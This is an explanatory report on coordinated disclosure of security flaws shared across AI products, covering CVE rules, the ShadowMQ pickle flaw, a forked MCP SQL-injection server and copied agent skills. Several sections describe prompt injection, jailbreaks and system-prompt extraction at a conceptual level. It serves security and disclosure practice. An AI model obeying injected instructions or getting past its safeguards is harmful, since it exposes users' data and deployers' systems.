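# Coordinated disclosure of vulnerabilities shared by many AI products

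## What is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, and who makes an AI product?

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the practice of privately telling those who can fix a security flaw about it first, then telling the public on an agreed date. Researchers and software companies developed it for ordinary software, where a flaw usually sits in one product and one company can repair it. It is less suited to products built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI assistants, because several organisations help make each product and many products may run on the same model or contain the same piece of code.

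A vulnerability is a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality (who can read the data), integrity (whether data and programs stay as they should be) or availability (whether the system works at all). "Flaw" is a broader term for any condition or behaviour that lets someone violate a safety or security policy. A chatbot that users can talk into giving dangerous advice has a flaw, but people in the field disagree about whether that flaw is a vulnerability.

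### One bug, from discovery to installation

Many programs use a free library called libcurl to send and receive data over a network. Debian's *CVE-2026-18924*, an entry in that Linux distribution's security tracker, describes an ordinary bug in libcurl. Under one particular setting, the library can keep using a piece of memory after releasing it. *An Overview of the Coordination Process* describes how such a bug is ideally handled. It comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), the oldest of the organizations that pass vulnerability reports between researchers and vendors.

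Coordinated disclosure begins with a finder, who discovers the bug, and a reporter, who tells the vendor about it. They are usually the same person. The vendor is whoever makes or maintains the product, and the reporter must first find the right address there. A prepared vendor publishes a disclosure policy that sets out where to send reports, which kinds of testing it allows and how soon it will answer. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide that the US cybersecurity agency wrote with the US National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts, recommends that the policy also contain a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against research done in good faith and within the stated rules. Some vendors also run a bug bounty, a programme that pays for valid reports, but a disclosure policy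 does not have to offer payment.

The vendor should acknowledge the report quickly; CISA suggests within two to three business days. It then checks that the bug is real, normally by reproducing it, and decides how urgent it is relative to its other work. Once work on a patch has started, the vendor tells the reporter when it expects to finish, and the reporter agrees to publish on the same day. Until then, everyone who knows of the bug keeps it secret, a period called the embargo. The reporter may test the patch before release. Towards the end of the embargo, both sides draft public notices and comment on each other's drafts. The vendor may also give the patch early to downstream vendors, the companies whose own products contain the library.

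The bug also needs a name before publication. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) ID, like the number in the title of Debian's page, is a public identifier that lets everyone refer to the same vulnerability. Without one, a Linux distributor, a scanner company and a hospital's IT department might not realise they were describing the same bug. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign these IDs, each within a stated scope. Many are vendors that number the bugs in their own products. Others, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), are open-source projects, research groups, national response teams and bug bounty companies. A CNA that makes one of its CVE IDs public has 72 hours to publish its record. The US National Vulnerability Database then adds its own entry, with details such as a severity score.

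On the agreed day the vendor releases the patch and an advisory, a public notice that names the affected versions and the fix or workaround. CISA would also like the advisory to include the root cause, the CVE ID, any sign that attackers have already used the bug, and credit to the researcher if the researcher wants it. Customers often skip updates they see no reason to install, and the agencies advise against silent fixes, in which a vendor repairs a bug but leaves it out of the release notes.

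None of this protects anybody until the deployer, the organisation that runs the software, installs the patch. In the libcurl case, Debian's tracker lists the bug as fixed in its two development branches but still present in bookworm and trixie, two releases that people run on working machines. The bug already has a name, a public description and a patch, and anyone who reads the tracker, including attackers, can see which releases are still vulnerable.

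A coordinator joins when this direct exchange breaks down or grows too large, for instance because the vendor does not answer or the reporter cannot tell whose products the bug affects. CERT/CC may decline even a valid report if the bug is minor or its staff are short of time. If it accepts, it contacts the vendor, sets an embargo that typically runs 45 days from the first contact attempt, and helps warn downstream vendors. It has the final say over what appears on its own site. The arrangement is voluntary, and the reporter still owns the information and may publish it at any time.

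### Silence, full publication and the course between them

A finder has other choices, and CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* distinguishes four. Under no disclosure, everyone who knows about the vulnerability keeps it private, sometimes under a non-disclosure agreement. Under private disclosure, the vendor tells its own customers and nobody else, which works only if it can reach them all. Limited disclosure gives the public enough information to protect itself but withholds the technical detail. Full disclosure publishes everything, typically with working exploit code, and sometimes without warning the vendor.

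People have defended both ends of that range for understandable reasons. Those who favour silence hope that attackers will never find a bug nobody mentions. But someone else can find whatever the first person found, and a vendor under no pressure may leave the bug unfixed for years. Those who favour full disclosure argue that customers deserve to know what they are running, that publicity forces vendors to act, and that other researchers need the details to confirm a finding. However, full disclosure gives attackers the details on the same day as defenders, who have no patch yet.

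Disclosure practice has shifted between these positions. The US defence research agency DARPA had CERT/CC set up in November 1988, after the Morris worm, a self-copying program, disrupted much of the early internet. The mailing list Bugtraq opened five years later, partly out of frustration with CERT/CC, and its members published vulnerabilities whether or not the vendor had responded. Hernan, who led CERT/CC's vulnerability handling team, announced a compromise on Bugtraq in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2000). From 9 October 2000, the centre would publish vulnerabilities 45 days after they were first reported, whether or not a patch existed, with exceptions for unusual cases. It would still not publish exploit code. Hernan told ZDNet UK (2000) that the industry was "moving away from polar extremes".

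CERT/CC still uses a 45-day deadline. In its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, it argues that a shorter deadline would not produce patches any faster, since large organisations already find 45 days hard to meet, and that waiting indefinitely leaves researchers feeling they must publish to make the vendor act. The period is shorter when there is evidence that attackers are using the bug, and longer when fixing it means changing a technical standard. This argument rests more on long experience than on measurement. CERT/CC concedes that data on the results of silence are hard to find, since nobody can count the vulnerabilities that stayed hidden. The logic is still fairly robust, because the embargo gives users a chance of having a patch on the day attackers learn of the bug, and the deadline gives the vendor a reason to write one.

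All of it presupposes a vendor who can make the repair.

### The layers of an AI product

A shop might put a support chatbot on its website that looks up customers' orders and tells them where their parcels are. The shop probably wrote none of the chatbot, even though customers see it as the shop's.

A shop's support chatbot is built on a large language model, which a model provider has trained and offers either through an online interface or as downloadable weights, the files of numbers that make up the trained model. A framework or library is ready-made code that passes text to the model, keeps track of the conversation and calls other programs when the model outputs a request for them. A connection protocol sets the common format for requests and results exchanged between the model's side and outside tools, in this case the shop's order database. The best-known example is the Model Context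 Protocol, and the NSA issued guidance on its security design in May 2026. An application vendor assembles these parts into the chatbot and sells it to shops, which are the deployers.

| Layer | What it can change | What is out of its reach |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model's training and safeguards; which version it serves online | The chatbot's access to orders; copies of the weights that others have downloaded |
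| Framework or library | Its own code, in a new release | Whether products that contain it move to that release |
| Connection protocol | The written specification and any official software for it | Other people's implementations |
| Application vendor | The chatbot's standing instructions, its filters and permissions, its choice of model and library | The inside of a model it rents |
| Deployer | Settings, the data it connects, whether the chatbot is switched on | The application's code and the model |

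One company can occupy several layers, as when a model provider sells its own chatbot. The speed of repair differs considerably between layers. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017, since revised online) describes software that a vendor hosts itself as comparatively easy to fix, because the vendor can usually update most customers quickly, while installed software must wait for each deployer to act. An AI product can combine both kinds, so the provider may replace the hosted model overnight while a library inside the chatbot stays a year out of date.

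Suppose the chatbot shows one customer another customer's address. The model provider could train the model to refuse such requests more reliably. The application vendor could restrict the lookup to the logged-in customer's orders. The shop could disconnect the order database, which would make the chatbot less useful. All three would help, but only the application vendor's fix keeps the lookup running and works regardless of what text the model produces. A reporter who sees only the website cannot tell which layer is at fault, and may well write to the shop, the only party in the chain without access to the code.

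### Prompt injection, jailbreaks and output that varies

The address might have leaked through an ordinary programming error or through prompt injection, in which a model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. A language model receives the application vendor's standing instructions, the customer's question and any documents the chatbot looks up as one run of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish instructions it should follow from material it should only read. A stranger who can place words where the chatbot will read them, such as in a product review or an incoming email, may therefore be able to steer it. The damage depends on what the application vendor and the shop have connected to the chatbot. Injected text may make it say something foolish, and could also trigger refunds if the chatbot can issue them.

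A jailbreak, also called a safeguard bypass, is input with which a user gets a model to produce output that its safeguards are meant to refuse. The user wants that output, whereas in a typical prompt injection the user is a victim of hostile text from someone else. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice, because a shop that deploys a model also regards its own customers as an untrusted source.

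Both complicate the step that the ordinary process depends on most, in which the vendor reproduces the bug. The libcurl bug occurs under definite conditions, and an engineer can find the faulty lines, correct them and explain why the correction works. Many language-model products, by contrast, can give different answers to the same input. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, observe that machine-learning models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states, and that everyone expects such models to make some mistakes. Their example is a spam filter, where one missed email gives the vendor almost no information and a report becomes valuable when it describes a repeatable way around the filter. A report about a model therefore has to include evidence of how often the failure occurs.

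Suppose an input succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts, each independent of the others. A vendor who tries it 20 times has a 36 per cent chance (0.95 to the power of 20) of seeing no success and closing a true report as unreproducible. The vendor needs 59 attempts to bring that risk below 5 per cent. Confirming a fix is harder. If 300 attempts after the change all fail, the vendor can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the success rate is now below about 1 per cent. At a rate of 1 per cent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. These figures also assume that the attacker uses the same wording. A different wording may have a different success rate, which the vendor has not measured.

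Ordinary software also has intermittent bugs, but its vendor has a fixed, numbered version and source code to read. Cattell and colleagues point out that users of a hosted model often cannot see which version they are using, and that once the provider has changed the model, nobody outside can reproduce the original problem. The fix may be retraining, which also changes much else about the model. Developers told Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) that to repair a flaw they need to know the model, the version and how the reporter reached it. *FLARE-AI*, the resulting study of reporting systems for AI flaws, gives the example of Anthropic's model Claude, which people use in several versions and modes through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. Most of the reporting forms in the study asked only for the model's name, or left the rest to an open text box.

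### A flaw with many owners

CERT/CC met the larger difficulty before chatbots were common. It had published a notice about a weakness that lets an attacker cause image classifiers and similar systems to misclassify an input by making small, deliberate changes to it. The weakness affected every classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors. CERT/CC asked whom it should coordinate with. The inventors of the method could write another paper, but that would not fix systems already in use. The right people to tell were the developers who had used the method, but there was no list of them, and outsiders could not easily learn whether a given product relied on it.

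The support chatbot is a more everyday example of the same problem. If its weakness lies in the model, the library or the protocol, other application vendors have probably built it into their own products, each of which has deployers. Longpre and colleagues found that organisations receiving a report about an AI flaw do not pass it on by default, so the finder has to notify every affected party separately. When someone reports a libcurl bug, there is one vendor to validate the report, one embargo to keep and one disclosure date to agree on. How would that process work for a flaw shared by hundreds of vendors and deployers, many of whom do not know they are affected?

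## How does one flaw end up in many AI products?

A shared flaw is the same weakness in several products, and how to disclose it depends largely on how it got there. If the products all contain the same library, one team can write the fix, and vendors can check their component lists to see whether they need it. If developers copied the code by hand or made the same mistake separately, each product needs its own fix, and usually nobody has a list of the affected products.

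### Common libraries and common models

The libcurl bug is the simplest case. The reporter needs to tell only the maintainers, and a single fix covers every product that contains the library once vendors and deployers adopt it.

Downloadable models are components too. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) tracked 16,977 models it had flagged as vulnerable. Public code on GitHub referred to 3,757 of them (22 per cent), in 5,040 repositories (project folders). Only 68 of the models appeared in repositories that produce installable software packages, but those repositories produced 185 packages. These figures overstate live use somewhat, because public repositories include many abandoned experiments. If the provider replaces a faulty model, people who download it again get the replacement, but anyone who has already trained another model from the faulty one has to repair theirs separately.

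### ShadowMQ: code copied between projects

An inference server is the program that runs a model and answers requests from applications. Several widely used ones are open source. Large installations spread the work over many machines that send each other messages.

In 2024, researchers at the security company Oligo examined Llama Stack, Meta's framework for building on its models (Lumelsky, *ShadowMQ*, 2025). Llama Stack received messages through a library called ZeroMQ and unpacked them with pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. Pickled data contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and Python carries them out when it loads the data. Llama Stack did not check who had sent a message, so anyone who could reach it over the network could run their own code on the server. Meta replaced pickle with JSON, a format that holds only data. It published a CVE ID on 23 October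 2024, according to GCVE's copy of the record, *CVE-2024-50050* (2024).

Oligo then found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server, and reported that Sarathi-Serve, a research framework from Microsoft, was also vulnerable. In SGLang, the vulnerable file began with the comment "Adapted from vLLM". Modular had borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. Lumelsky shows a similar weakness in Meta's and NVIDIA's code but no comparable evidence of copying, so those two may have been separate mistakes.

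Each project dealt with its own copy in its own way:

- **TensorRT-LLM.** NVIDIA added a check that messages come from someone holding a secret key. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23254* (2025) gives 1 May 2025 as the publication date and lists all versions before 0.18.2 as affected.
- **vLLM.** Lumelsky lists this one as fixed, because a safe new engine had replaced the vulnerable one as the default. The CVE record of 6 May, MITRE's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration* (2025), is less reassuring. The maintainers decided not to fix the old engine, since it was already off by default and the repair was "fairly invasive". They advised anyone still running it across several machines to use a secure network.
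- **Max Server.** Modular patched it in June 2025, according to Lumelsky, but the public record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-60455* (2025), dates from 18 November. It limits the flaw to versions before 25.6 with an experimental feature switched on. The fields for vendor, product and version contain only "n/a", so a scanner that matches those fields against a list of installed software would miss it.
- **Sarathi-Serve and SGLang.** When Lumelsky published on 13 November 2025, Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable. SGLang's maintainers had acknowledged Oligo's analysis, but their fixes were incomplete.

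SGLang's GitHub page listed xAI, LinkedIn and Oracle Cloud among its adopters. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet. These include connections used by unrelated software, and Lumelsky identifies only some of them as belonging to working inference servers.

On 4 February 2026 Igor Stepansky of Orca Security reported the same weakness in two more SGLang modules, to the maintainers and to CERT/CC on the same day. Developers had added one of the modules on 5 November 2025, about a week before Lumelsky's article. A different team within the project maintained the other. Stepansky counted more than 20 places in SGLang's code that load pickle data. CERT/CC wrote to the maintainers directly on 17 February, got no reply, and drafted a patch itself, finding a third vulnerability in the process. It published its notice on 12 March, two weeks before the date it had originally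 confirmed, while the maintainers had still not responded. By 7 April the notice listed version 0.5.10 as the fix for all three vulnerabilities.

Fixing the flaw in vLLM could not fix it in any of the other projects. Each project that copied the code had to write its own fix, and someone had to find and notify each one, with little evidence to work from besides a comment at the top of a file.

### Copies that stop following their source

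Oligo found its copies by reading source code. More recent studies have measured copying on a large scale, especially of agent skills. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that a coding agent such as Claude Code follows with its user's permissions. Developers share skills mostly by copying the folder, so there is no version number to compare and no channel for delivering fixes.

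In *Skill Constellations*, Seddik (2026) used dated GitHub histories to reconstruct about 2.2 million cases of a repository acquiring a skill. Only 20.9 per cent of copies followed a later edit of their source. Among groups of identical copies, 11.1 per cent of changes reached every member. Seddik compares this with an earlier study in which ordinary copied code files took up security fixes from their source in 47 to 84 per cent of cases. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because Seddik counted edits of every kind and people have more reason to adopt a security fix than a change of wording. Still, if a disclosure ended once the source file was repaired, most copies would probably remain unfixed.

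Finding the source is also hard. An installation program had recorded the skill's source for 1,534 folders, and Seddik's method identified the same source for only 26.7 per cent of them. It usually pointed to a large catalogue that had passed the skill on. A reporter who traced a skill back through public copies could easily contact a catalogue owner who had never edited the skill.

Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, compared the contents of 137,470 skills, which also catches copies that someone has renamed or partly rewritten. Two-thirds of the skills had at least one close relative, and 95 per cent of the matching pairs had different authors. The researchers then took 938 skills containing code patterns that security scanners look for and found 6,376 relatives, of which 2,676 contained the same pattern. A matching pattern is only a reason to inspect a skill,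 and many of these may be harmless. But a reporter who found a real flaw in one popular skill might have to contact hundreds of people they don't know.

Coding agents also copy code, without a person choosing what to copy. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) tested agents on 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects, asking them to complete code where a mistake could corrupt memory. The agents wrote vulnerable code more often when the existing code was insecure. Instructing them to be careful about security reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. Code produced this way may not include a comment naming its origin.

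### A reference server with 5,000 forks

Companies that publish a protocol often publish example programs with it, called reference implementations, as Anthropic did for the Model Context Protocol (MCP). One of Anthropic's examples was an MCP server, a program that gives a model access to a tool or data source. It connected models to SQLite, a small database system. The server inserted users' text directly into its database commands, so users could add their own commands. This weakness, called SQL injection, is decades old, and the standard fix is to pass the user's text to the database separately from the command.

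*Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent*, by the security company Trend Micro, reports that Anthropic archived the repository on 29 May 2025. By then developers had forked it (made their own copies) more than 5,000 times. Trend Micro reported the flaw privately on 11 June. Anthropic replied that the flaw was "out of scope" because the repository was an archived demonstration, and it planned no patch. Trend Micro considered the flaw more serious than ordinary SQL injection because an attacker could use it to store a prompt injection for an AI agent to read later.

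Anthropic had some grounds for its answer. The code was clearly labeled as not meant for production use, and patching the archived original would not have changed any of the forks. But a patch would have given fork owners a fix to copy, and an advisory would have given them a reason to look for the problem. Trend Micro published its own repair instructions instead.

The number of products that inherited the flaw is uncertain. Trend Micro infers that thousands of agents contain the code, and that many of them are likely in production. The number of forks cannot prove this, because people also fork a repository to study it or propose a change, and may never run their copy.

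Download figures for a sister project are better evidence of use. Datadog Security Labs' *Mcp Vulnerability Case Study* (2025) reported on 21 August that Anthropic's reference server for Postgres, a larger database system, also allowed SQL injection. Anthropic had retired that server on 10 July, but the old package still had 21,000 downloads a week. Automated systems can account for many downloads, but that figure is hard to explain if everyone had stopped using it. Zed Industries had fixed its own fork, while the fix for the reference server existed only in an unreleased version.

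At least one person who had built on the SQLite example repaired it too. In *SQLite MCP Server (Upgraded)*, a post on the Cursor code editor's forum, the maintainer of a derived server described adding SQL injection tests because of news reports about a vulnerability in the original. Fork owners who missed the news did not get that warning. *SQLite MCP Server*, the original's page on Python's public package index, PyPI, lists the project as archived with no new releases expected, but its opening notice does not mention the flaw.

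### Protocols and defaults

Sometimes developers follow a protocol's instructions correctly and still end up with a weakness, because the flaw is in the protocol or its official software. MCP's method of starting programs on a user's own computer may be an example. Assured (2026) quotes the company Ox Security as finding a vulnerability in many projects that use this method, though whether the design is at fault is disputed. The organisation in charge of a protocol can change the specification and any official software kits, but each developer who built on the old version must then update, and the organisation may not know who they are.

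An insecure default spreads in a similar way. A platform that creates apps for its customers may give every new app the same starting settings, which customers tend not to change. Some apps built with Lovable, a service that generates web apps from written descriptions, exposed their data because they lacked access rules. The platform can correct the default for all future apps at once, but existing apps may keep the old setting until the platform or their owners change it, so the platform also has to tell its customers.

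SGLang had this problem in addition to the pickle flaw. When a deployer switched on its image-generation server, the program accepted messages from any network it could reach, because the code ignored the setting meant to restrict this. CERT/CC's draft patch made the program accept messages only from the same machine by default, which would have blocked remote attacks even while some of the pickle code remained. A default can also limit the damage from a flaw nobody repairs, as with vLLM's old engine, which was off by default for new users.

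### Behaviour common to many models

Some flaws spread without any shared code. Model providers use similar training methods and overlapping text, which may be why a jailbreak for one model often works on others. Longpre and colleagues call these universal flaws. CERT/CC has published a note about two jailbreaks that worked on several companies' models. As with other AI flaws, the finder is responsible for notifying every provider.

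Each model provider has to change its own model or filters, because one provider's fix doesn't protect the others. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta point out in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) that several parties may be able to reduce the harm from a failure that transfers between models. For instance, an application vendor can limit what its product does with the model's output while it waits for the provider's fix. This is a reason to notify application vendors too, although a reporter will rarely know which model each vendor uses.

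### The same mistake, made separately

Developers who build similar products face similar problems and can solve them in the same insecure way. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 251 vulnerabilities publicly recorded since the start of 2024 in 18 projects for training, running and connecting models. Many fell into recurring patterns. Eleven vulnerabilities across seven projects let an attacker choose a web address for the server to fetch, nine across five projects involved unsafe loading of model files, and sixteen across four projects allowed someone to exhaust a server's resources.

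These counts alone don't rule out copying, but Dong and colleagues also compared two training tools closely. LLaMA-Factory and ms-swift both let a user select an add-on for a model and then loaded the file without a safety check. LLaMA-Factory loaded it directly and ms-swift did so through a separate command, so a search for duplicated code would have missed the shared flaw.

The researchers then used known vulnerabilities to guide their search of other projects. They found more than 20 unreported vulnerabilities; maintainers had acknowledged 11 of these, and four had received CVE IDs. In the main test, on 20 projects, their tool and two rival tools together found 69 likely vulnerabilities. Their tool missed 45 of them, so there are probably more to find. This complicates disclosure, because an advisory about one product gives attackers a good idea of what to look for in its competitors,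 whose maintainers may have had no warning.

Flaws also recur across MCP servers. Akamai reviewed about 300 official ones and found vulnerabilities in the servers for three database products, Apache Doris, Apache Pinot and Alibaba RDS. All three had missing or faulty checks between the server and the database. Three is a small share of 300, though Akamai's automated review may have missed others. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested 414 servers running on the open internet, and 68 of the vulnerabilities it found received identifiers in GitHub's advisory database.

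There is no settled count of MCP vulnerabilities. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 119 CVE records and accepted 24 as genuine, rejecting the others partly because the abbreviation "MCP" has other meanings. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) accepted 35 in open-source servers alone, from a similar search of 116 records. Both used data from February 2026. Most vulnerabilities in the first collection were of a few familiar kinds, such as running a user's input as a system command or opening files outside the permitted folder. The second collection eventually grew to 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers, so a researcher who wanted them all fixed would have to contact nearly as many projects as there were vulnerabilities.

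A product can get a flaw by more than one of these routes, as SGLang did, and the reporter then has to follow each one.

| Route | Where the fix has to happen | Whom to notify |
|---|---|---|
| Common library or model | In the component, then in each product that contains it | The component's maintainers first, then downstream vendors and deployers |
| Code copied between projects | In every copy | The original project and every project that copied from it |
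| Forked reference implementation | In the original and in every fork | The publisher, owners of forks, and people still using the old package |
| Protocol or specification | In the specification and official kits, then in each implementation | The organisation in charge of the protocol, and everyone who has implemented it |
| Insecure platform default | In the platform's settings, and in apps that already exist | The platform, then its customers |
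| Behaviour common to many models | In each model or its filters; application vendors can limit the harm | Every affected model provider, and application vendors where the reporter can identify them |
| Same mistake made independently | In each product | Each vendor separately |

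## When does a model's behaviour count as a vulnerability?

Nobody disputes that SQL injection in a database server is a vulnerability, even when the publisher declines to fix it. People agree much less about whether the term covers a chatbot that writes malware if a user phrases the request cleverly, or an assistant that follows instructions hidden in an email. Whether a flaw is classed as a vulnerability determines whether it can have a CVE ID, and often whether a report goes to the vendor's security team or to the people who handle content complaints.

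### The CVE definition

The CVE Program's current rules, version 4.2.0, took effect on 25 August 2026. They define a vulnerability in two parts. The first covers exploitable weaknesses that harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The second is broader and covers "conditions or behaviors" that let someone violate an "explicit or implicit security policy". A model provider's list of requests that its model must refuse is clearly an explicit policy. It is harder to say whether it is a *security* policy, since a ban on writing ransomware protects the ransomware's eventual victims but doesn't improve the security of the model or its users.

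Three of the rules bear directly on AI products:

- **4.1.2** tells CNAs not to count behaviour that has no security impact. Its examples of impact are more access for an attacker, less availability for the target, and "another violation of security policy", which leads back to the question of what such a policy is.
- **4.1.6** tells them not to count ways around "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation techniques. It makes exceptions for a technique that is "fundamentally ineffective" and for a specific vulnerability in the way someone has implemented it.
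- **4.2.3** forbids a CNA to decide solely on the type of technology, and gives AI as an example.

Only 4.2.3 is mandatory. The other two are recommendations, so a CNA with a good reason may depart from them.

Rule 4.1.6 seems to fit the safeguards around a language model well. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt gets the AI to disregard them. The proof builds on Gödel's incompleteness theorems and implies that all such guardrails are imperfect. It does not show that the prompt is easy to find. A filter that anyone can defeat with a widely known phrase might still come under the exception for ineffective techniques. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) accepts that jailbreaks will persist but argues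 that developers can harden their defences enough to keep successful attacks to a minimum.

Earlier decisions about machine-learning filters were not very consistent. Cattell and colleagues compare two of them. A weakness in Proofpoint's email filter received a CVE ID, CVE-2019-20634, although exploiting it meant collecting many examples with their scores and training a copy of the filter. A weakness in Cylance's malware detector got a public note from CERT/CC but no CVE ID. Proofpoint at least had something specific to change, the amount of information its system gave out.

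The rules also say that if a supplier determines that its product has a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree (4.1.1). A model provider could therefore probably get jailbreaks of its own model onto the CVE list by declaring them vulnerabilities. A CNA that cannot reach a clear decision should assign an ID anyway (4.4.3), so that people can discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue under one name. What counts as a vulnerability can also change over time. Faster computers turned once-acceptable encryption into a vulnerability (4.1.13), and if a consensus forms around a new kind of issue, the programme must consider changing its rules (4.4.4).

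### The AI Working Group and CWE-1427

AI and vulnerability specialists formed the CVE AI Working Group in August 2024 to clarify this. In January 2025, the group was drafting a document on when AI-related vulnerabilities should get CVE IDs, according to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025), which approves the programme's rules. By 1 October, it had a draft playbook for organisations that release AI products, covering prompt injection and the unsafe loading of model files (CVE Board, 2025). The group emphasised that most issues arise in the applications of models, not in the models themselves. The discussion also covered the need to distinguish more precisely between vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploits. No final version seems to have been published, and the part of the 2026 rules on recognising a vulnerability does not mention AI.

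Keller gives a second-hand but more specific account of the group's early conclusions in *No CVE, no problem?*, a blog post from the security company Zafran. A prompt injection that only gets past a filter should generally not receive a CVE ID, but one that produces a classic security weakness, such as exposure of personal data, can. These conclusions mostly apply rules 4.1.6 and 4.1.2 to language models.

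The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) accompanies the list of individual vulnerabilities and catalogues the types of mistake behind them. MITRE's *CWE-1427*, added in November 2024, covers prompt injection. It applies to products that build prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish a user's input from the developer's instructions. MITRE describes the consequences as "entirely contextual". The model might output a racial slur or, if its output feeds a program that executes code, an attacker might run software on the machine.

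CWE-1427 is narrower than it looks, since MITRE cautions that a jailbreak, or an injection that arrives through a third party's document, may have a different root cause and belong under a different entry. Its formal title, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", borrows the idea of neutralizing input from SQL injection, where it fits better. MITRE rates cleaning untrusted input as highly effective, but concedes in the same entry that a model often cannot tell which instructions are malicious. In mid-November 2026, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page from the Luxembourg incident response centre CIRCL, listed 29 CVE records under CWE-1427.

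### Judging by the outcome

On one view, model behaviour needs no special treatment. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) set out the reasoning in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*: a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability, whether it works by SQL injection or by prompt injection. A customer whose address leaks is harmed equally in both cases. This approach agrees with rule 4.2.3 and lets vendors use their existing reporting channels.

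NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* takes the argument further and locates the vulnerability in the software around the model. NVIDIA compares the model to a database. When an application passes an attacker's query to a database, the database runs it as designed, and the application is at fault. Before assigning a CVE ID to a model, NVIDIA would ask whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is particular to that model, so that an ID would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is almost always no. It allows one possible exception, for a model that somebody has deliberately poisoned in training, because people can identify the file containing the faulty weights and replace it.

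The database comparison is imperfect because an application can completely separate SQL data from SQL commands, but no application can completely separate data from instructions in a prompt. The vendor does not have to make the model immune, though, because it can limit what the model can reach, as with the restricted order lookup in the shop's chatbot.

NVIDIA's test of particularity is more troublesome because it rules out behaviour that many models share. NVIDIA argues that an ID covering every model would only restate a known class of attack. That is true for a deployer deciding what to update, but less convincing for researchers and vendors who have to coordinate over a shared flaw and would benefit from a common name for it.

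Treating every bad outcome as a vulnerability could also lead to too many disclosures, because each new wording that steers an assistant might seem to deserve its own. mbgsec's *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025) objects to this. Counting missing restrictions instead of prompts largely solves the problem. If a hundred different emails can make an assistant forward private files because it lacks one permission check, that counts as one vulnerability.

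People can also disagree about whether a bad outcome has occurred. In November 2026 VulnCheck, a security company that is also a CNA, assigned a CVE ID to REMS, a monitoring product from OpsTree, because logged-in users could get its assistant to reveal the system prompt (the hidden instructions that the developer gives a model). VulnCheck reasoned that this would help an attacker write further injections. Anthropic holds that getting Claude to reveal its system prompt is not a cybersecurity risk, and publishes those prompts itself. Google (2023) accepts reports of this kind only if the prompt contains sensitive information. Google's rule seems the most sensible of the three because it depends on whether anything worth protecting has leaked.

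### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure

Some serious failures do not compromise anyone's data or systems. For example, an independent auditor might certify a model as unbiased, and someone might later find it is biased against a group the auditor never examined. The people affected need to know, and the vendor should get a chance to fix the model, but there is no attacker and nothing to exploit.

Cattell and colleagues propose handling such cases through a separate process, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure. They define a flaw as unexpected model behaviour outside the model's "defined intent and scope". The vendor records the intent and scope in an extended version of the model card, the public document that describes a model. Intent consists of a mission statement and, where possible, measurable promises. One of their examples is a malware detector that wrongly flags one harmless file in 1,000 (a false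 positive rate of 0.001) and misses one malicious file in ten (a false negative rate of 0.1). Scope lists the known problems that the vendor cannot or will not fix in the next year.

A reporter submits inputs with the outputs that the model should not have produced; one example is enough to start. The vendor checks whether the examples support the report, then whether the behaviour is within scope and contradicts the stated intent. If the vendor rejects the report, the reporter can appeal to an independent panel. The panel can look at confidential test results and judge whether the reporter's examples were typical or carefully picked. Cattell and colleagues argue that a vendor should not decide alone, especially when nobody else can verify the problem.

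This covers far more than the CVE definition, but it lets the vendor write the standard. If the card is vague, little behaviour will violate it, and one of the paper's sample scope statements describes a language model with no protections, for which prompt injections are out of scope. The proposal partly remedies this by bringing a use of the model into scope once it becomes common enough, whether or not the vendor planned for it, and by letting the panel recommend publishing a serious harm that is still out of scope. The paper defines "common" as a percentage of users or a number of deployments but doesn't give a figure. It also assumes that vendors will take part because they want to hear about problems early, which may not be enough to make them accept a panel that can overrule them.

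In *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*, AI Village's page for a public model-testing event, Cattell explains that the paper does not discuss the drawbacks of the process mostly because the process was untested. The event was meant to try out parts of it.

### Jailbreaks in the user's own session

Google's bug bounty excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations that users produce in their own sessions, which Google directs to a separate channel for content problems. Google kept the exclusion when it launched a dedicated AI bounty in October 2025. SecurityWeek quotes it as saying that a reward programme is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues". Piao and colleagues found that most vendors whose policies address jailbreaks also exclude them.

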